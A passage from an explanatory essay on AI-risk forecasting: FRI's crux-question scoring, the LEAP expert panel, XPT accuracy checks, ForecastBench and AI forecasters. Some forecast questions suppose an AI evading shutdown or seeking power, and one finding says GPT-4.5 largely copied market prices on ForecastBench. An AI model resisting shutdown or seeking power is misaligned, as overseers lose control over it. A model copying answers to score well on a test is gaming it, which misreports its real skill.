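where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. FRI then divides by the score of a perfect question, one that would reveal whether AI causes extinction. Clara's question scores about 14% of that maximum. If she thought some other event would raise her forecast to 60% but was only 0.5% likely, it would score about 1%, because she almost certainly won't learn anything from it.

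Value of discrimination measures whether an answer would bring two people closer together. Suppose Dan agrees with Clara that the risk is 30% if an AI evades shutdown and 5% if none does, but thinks such an evasion is only 2% likely. His overall forecast is then 5.5%, which is 4.5 points below hers, and the two will agree completely once the question resolves. Suppose instead that Dan, like Clara, gives the evasion a 20% chance but would put the risk at 1% whether or not it happened. They start nine points apart and would end up 29 points apart if it happened and four if it didn't, so the gap they can expect, weighted by those chances, is still nine. (FRI's own measure uses a logarithmic scale; percentage points are used here for simplicity.) A good crux for a pair is therefore an event whose likelihood they disagree about but whose implications for the risk they agree on, and the METR question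 met only one of these two conditions.

### Which questions scored best

Eight superforecasters, all sceptics from the adversarial collaboration, spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. FRI used these quick judgments, along with those of people standing in for the concerned experts, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then examined 13 of the questions more carefully, and 11 concerned experts each answered a random selection of the list. These questions scored well with at least one group:

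| Question | Superforecasters (average share of maximum value) | Concerned experts (average share of maximum value) |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
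| By 2070, AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians neglect safety | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

As in the adversarial collaboration, superforecasters cared most about visible harm and the experts gave more weight to alignment. But FRI drew both samples from the same small pool of people, so this is not independent confirmation. The rankings are also uncertain, because none of the differences between questions was statistically significant. Most of the average score for the question about voting and money comes from a single superforecaster, for whom it scored 25% of the maximum.

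McCaslin and colleagues also compared their questions with popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, FRI's were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters. But the comparison favored FRI, because the superforecasters who rated the questions had also helped screen FRI's list for informative ones, whereas FRI chose the other questions mainly for their popularity. People on those sites write questions because the answers interest them, and rarely to learn about extinction. The result shows that a deliberate search can find more informative questions, but it doesn't show how much the interviews contributed.

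The study also couldn't separate expertise from opinion, because every expert rater was worried and every superforecaster was sceptical. It measured what people said would change their minds, which may differ from what actually changes them.

In the adversarial collaboration, FRI had asked about each crux separately. In a follow-up, seven of the superforecasters considered four high-scoring questions together. Their average forecast of extinction would rise to about 11 times its starting value if all four events happened, and fall to about a third of it if none did. Several warning signs together might therefore persuade sceptics even if no single one would. Anyone can forecast ten of FRI's questions through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

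### A larger panel

Both studies relied on a few people with strong views. LEAP, FRI's recurring expert survey, is much larger and asks mostly about measurable developments. FRI launched it in June 2025 and published the first results that November. The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer many of the same questions. FRI planned to run monthly waves for three years to track how views changed and eventually see whose forecasts were accurate.

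In the first three waves, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist 18% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The public's median was 10%. Experts expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US rideshare trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27%. The public expected 12%. Experts thought white-collar employment would grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued.

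Profession explained little of the disagreement. FRI made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups and found significant differences in 32, not many more than chance would produce. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than computer scientists, and people in the AI industry were not noticeably more optimistic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts.

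Forecasters can also disagree about AI while giving similar forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters gave similar figures on most questions in the fourth wave. But some forecasters attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies multiply their revenue without adding staff.

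### The three-scenario question

LEAP's most criticised question described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the "rapid" scenario, it writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human programmer and develops new cures for cancer. FRI first reported that the average expert gave a 28% chance of slow progress and a 23% chance of rapid progress.

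One reader objected that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, which left no option for people who expected less. One of the report's authors replied that panellists were choosing the *best match*, which would still be "slow" if progress were slower than described, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The reply makes the forced choice less of a problem, but it also shows how differently people can read the same description.

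The reader's other, more serious objection was that FRI had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities. A forecaster might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The correct answer to FRI's question would then be 20% for "rapid", even though the forecaster gives rapid progress no chance.

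FRI worded the question this way so that a later vote of the panel could settle it. FRI can then reward accurate forecasts, much as it did with reciprocal scoring in the XPT. The author initially defended calling the results probabilities, but by early December 2025 FRI had corrected the report and its announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Nobody can recover the experts' actual probabilities from those answers.

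Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) also criticizes an FRI summary, arguing that the blog post on the fifth wave left out nuance from the full report about when AI would beat superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in that question.

### Forecasts from 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked LEAP's experts and superforecasters about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, assuming they do agree, the median date was 2050 for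 experts and 2047 for superforecasters. FRI avoided its earlier mistake by asking for the probability of a panel vote. But the dates leave out the 20% chance, on the median expert's forecast, that no such vote happens by 2100. Including it would move the experts' date for an even chance of AGI to between 2050 and 2065.

In the XPT, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. Later forecasts are weak evidence that superforecasters have since caught up, because they use different definitions and come from different people. Better evidence of changing views comes from 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20.

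The next wave, in May and June 2026, asked about catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's forecasts depended heavily on how fast AI advances by 2030:

| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts who disagree about the pace of AI progress may therefore disagree about the risk for that reason alone, which makes the pace a plausible crux. How informative this crux is would also depend on how likely each expert thinks rapid progress is. The forecasts don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by the same factor, since worlds with slow and rapid progress may differ in other ways. The panel also expected benefits from rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid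 AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in the tenth wave, in June and July 2026, the median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress.

LEAP and the XPT define a catastrophe the same way, so their forecasts are roughly comparable. The XPT's AI specialists gave a median probability of 12% by 2100 without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, which is higher than LEAP's experts gave even assuming rapid progress. This partly supports the suspicion that the XPT attracted unusually worried specialists. But LEAP's panel includes many economists and policy researchers, and FRI asked them nearly four years later, both of which could have contributed to the gap.

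FRI's published summary gives no superforecaster medians for catastrophe, so readers cannot tell from it whether the XPT's gap between superforecasters and experts has narrowed. It does include them for a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave this a 70% chance and experts 62%. Superforecasters evidently expect serious accidents and attacks involving AI. In the earlier studies, they disagreed with worried experts about whether such harm could grow to threaten all of humanity.

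## Forecasts checked against what happened

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had resolved, and FRI could score forecasts that participants had made three years earlier. The AI questions had gone badly for everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these probabilities for what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
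| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but they too thought all four results unlikely.

Both groups underestimated progress on AI but overestimated it on climate technology, where the experts' error was larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their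 forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group of participants from the worst, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

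The rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have failed on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose sharply. Forecasts can therefore score well overall and still miss the sort of rapid change that policymakers most want to hear about in advance.

### Does accuracy show whose extinction forecasts to trust?

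FRI had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge the long-range forecasts. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. A modest correlation could still exist, because each participant answered only some of the questions, so individual scores contain a lot of luck that could hide it.

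The superforecasters' mistakes about AI benchmarks seem more directly relevant to whether their low estimates of extinction can be trusted. But an extinction forecast depends on both how capable AI will become and what very capable AI would do, and the benchmarks test only forecasts of capability. The XPT's two groups still disagreed sharply about the danger even when FRI asked them to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The four AI results are also fewer than four independent tests, since someone who failed to foresee the general improvement in language models would probably have missed all of them.

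The mistakes do give superforecasters a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. A forecaster can expect high scores and still think that benchmarks reveal little about progress towards human-level AI. But anyone whose low estimate of extinction risk depended on slow progress should now raise it. The benchmark results aren't evidence against the view that AI will become very capable and remain under control.

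The questions that resolve in 2030 bear more directly on the main dispute. They cover labour force participation in rich countries and the share of US output that comes from software and information services, so their answers will show whether capable AI has changed the economy. Another question is whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, which the few domain experts who answered thought 9% likely. FRI can then check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have distinctive views about extinction.

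The forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 will be much less informative. Both groups' medians for an AI catastrophe by then were below 0.5%, so if none occurs, their scores will be almost identical.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP's panellists made their first forecasts in 2025, when the progress that surprised the XPT's participants was already visible. Even so, many of the panellists' forecasts have turned out too low.

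In August and September 2025, FRI asked the panel about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of them by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-made solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

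That looks like a large underestimate, but FRI's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which it won't do until at least two years after publication. The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no", while the 2030 question is still open. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and a co-author of FRI's work on LEAP, noticed this rule when forecasting. He gives 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030 in FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. His 2% forecast will score extremely well even though AI solved a problem more than a year before the deadline.

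The panellists' written reasons are better evidence of what they expected from AI. Many of those with low forecasts cited the two-year rule, but others argued that current kinds of AI couldn't produce the conceptual breakthroughs these problems require. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that a solution might be a year or a year and a half away. People with low forecasts generally ignored this or dismissed it as corporate talk. His date was off by only a couple of months, though he was wrong about which company would get there first.

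Other forecasters did no better. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) recalls that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several other forecasts with events. Benjamin Todd is a member of the LEAP panel and expected faster progress than most of it. The table adds FRI's figures for METR's measure of task length:

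| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
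| METR's 80% time horizon | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |

The time horizon is the length of the software tasks that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. It was 1.5 hours when FRI began the survey on 20 April 2026. Before the survey closed, METR tested a new Anthropic model that nearly reached the year-end forecasts, as FRI acknowledged. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it to do so by 2028. In October, Todd thought a forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 was on track.

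METR's more recent work suggests that such forecasts will become harder to score. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A year-end time horizon may therefore be less precise than the forecasters expected.

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts had underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, because what they predicted for the next six months generally took six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

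This comparison probably exaggerates the overall error, because Todd chose which forecasts to discuss after seeing the results. Also, events in 2026 can show that a forecast for 2030 was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2030, so areas of unexpectedly fast progress attract attention years before areas of unexpectedly slow progress. These biases can't explain all of the error, since AI passed Todd's LiveCodeBench forecast, which was higher than most, a full year before its deadline.

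### How ForecastBench scores humans and machines

Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced ForecastBench because researchers had no standard set of questions for testing AI systems as forecasters. The answers to most AI benchmarks may be in a model's training data. ForecastBench avoids this problem because it includes only questions about events that haven't happened yet.

FRI issues 500 questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. One is whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual in a given month. The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One is whether fighting between India and Pakistan will cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date.

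The basic measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Suppose someone gives one event an 80% chance and another a 30% chance, and only the event they gave 80% happens. The score is

$$\frac{(0.8-1)^2 + (0.3-0)^2}{2} = \frac{0.04+0.09}{2} = 0.065$$

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

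Because the errors are squared, forecasters can expect the best score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% can expect a score of $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. Reporting 100% instead would bring a perfect score of 0 70% of the time and the worst possible score of 1 otherwise, for an expected score of 0.30.

Raw Brier scores are unfair when forecasters answer different questions, since some questions are much easier than others, so FRI adjusts for difficulty. For market questions, it uses the market's own Brier score to measure difficulty. For dataset questions, it uses a statistical model that estimates question difficulty and forecaster skill together.

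In October 2025, superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 (lower is better) and the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The public's median forecast had ranked second, behind the superforecasters', a year earlier, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025. Extending the trend in a straight line, FRI projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

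### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* identified systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one FRI observed about 41% of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind systems the figure was about 15%, so the evidence that they have caught up is weaker. None of these results rules out a real difference in accuracy.

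Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and then combines forecasts from several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions, which FRI considers the better test of judgment.

Good Judgment, which has a commercial stake in superforecasting, replied in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, so FRI had compared improving machines with people who stopped competing two years earlier, using questions those people never saw. It added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, with little chance to update, whereas Good Judgment's teams discuss and revise their forecasts.

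FRI had made part of this criticism itself, warning in its announcement that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Good Judgment's point about teamwork goes beyond these warnings and fairly limits what "parity with superforecasters" means. But the human score is the median of a group's forecasts, so it already benefits from combining many opinions, though not from discussion.

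Good Judgment also suspected the leading systems of copying market prices, as Bastani and colleagues had shown GPT-4.5 did. FRI gives competing systems the market's forecast from ten days before the deadline, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

An analyst writing under the name Dominus tested this on more than 420,000 resolved forecasts. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used ForecastBench's newer 0-to-100 index, on which higher is better:

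| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| FRI's baseline models, without market prices | 51.5 |
| FRI's baseline models, with market prices | 68.1 |
| Anyone submitting the price shown | 70.9 |
| Anyone submitting the newer price on the day of the deadline | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Good Judgment's suspicion about copying is largely right for ordinary models. They barely beat a constant forecast of 50% when they aren't given the market price, and when they are given it, they still do worse than the price itself. But copying cannot explain all of Cassi's score, which is higher than even the newer market price would earn. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and some used them in their reasoning.

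Dominus also found that, after allowing for the number of systems tested, no entry on the leaderboard, including Cassi and the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten the market. The adjustment is needed because FRI tests hundreds of entries, and a few will do well by luck. Good Judgment pointed out that one superforecaster had raised this concern in FRI's survey. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, so their score is also very uncertain.

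Comparing bots with current human forecasters avoids the problem of the old baseline. Metaculus regularly pits a team of ten professionals against the ten best bots on the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead, a statistical tie. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In July, Good Judgment cited the professionals' large leads at Metaculus as evidence that humans were ahead, but the summer results remove most of that support.

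Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). The evidence supports the claim that models roughly match the best humans on short-range questions, but not that they beat them.

FRI planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, which should give a more reliable comparison. It does not appear to have published results by early December.

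### AI forecasts of catastrophe

In September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that shows the median of four leading AI models' forecasts of catastrophes. At launch, the models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Models can answer hundreds of questions and update their forecasts as events unfold, which would be very expensive with human experts.

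AIRO's first forecasts gave a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. LEAP's experts gave 0.3%, 2% and 5%. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The forecast for 2030 was about 1.4 times as high under the assumption that AI capabilities would grow faster over the next six months than each model had forecast.

FRI cites the July ForecastBench results as some reason to take these numbers seriously. However, the systems it singled out in July came from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind, while the four models in AIRO came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In November, Alexander estimated that general-purpose models were about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

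A larger problem is that ForecastBench measures skill on questions that resolve quickly and often have useful past frequencies or market prices, which are not available for an AI catastrophe by 2050. The XPT had already found no link among humans between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-range risk, and nobody has yet shown one among AI systems.

Scoring AIRO's catastrophe forecast directly will not show much about its accuracy. If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, AIRO's 0.47% forecast will get a Brier score of about 0.00002, and the LEAP experts' 0.3% will get about 0.00001. Even a 5% forecast would score 0.0025, which is excellent by ForecastBench's standards. AIRO's forecasts of smaller incidents and over shorter periods may build up a more useful record, but they would test the models on events very different from the death of a tenth of humanity.

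AIRO links risk to AI capabilities through conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. But Alexander reports that about a year earlier FRI found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary forecasts. AI forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress, as humans do, and a forecast of AI catastrophe depends partly on that progress.

The four models' forecasts are also not independent of one another. The models probably learned from much of the same text, which may include FRI's published forecasts. AIRO's 12.3% for 2100 is almost identical to the 12% that the XPT's AI specialists gave in 2022, but that agreement adds little support to either number if the models' training text included the earlier one.
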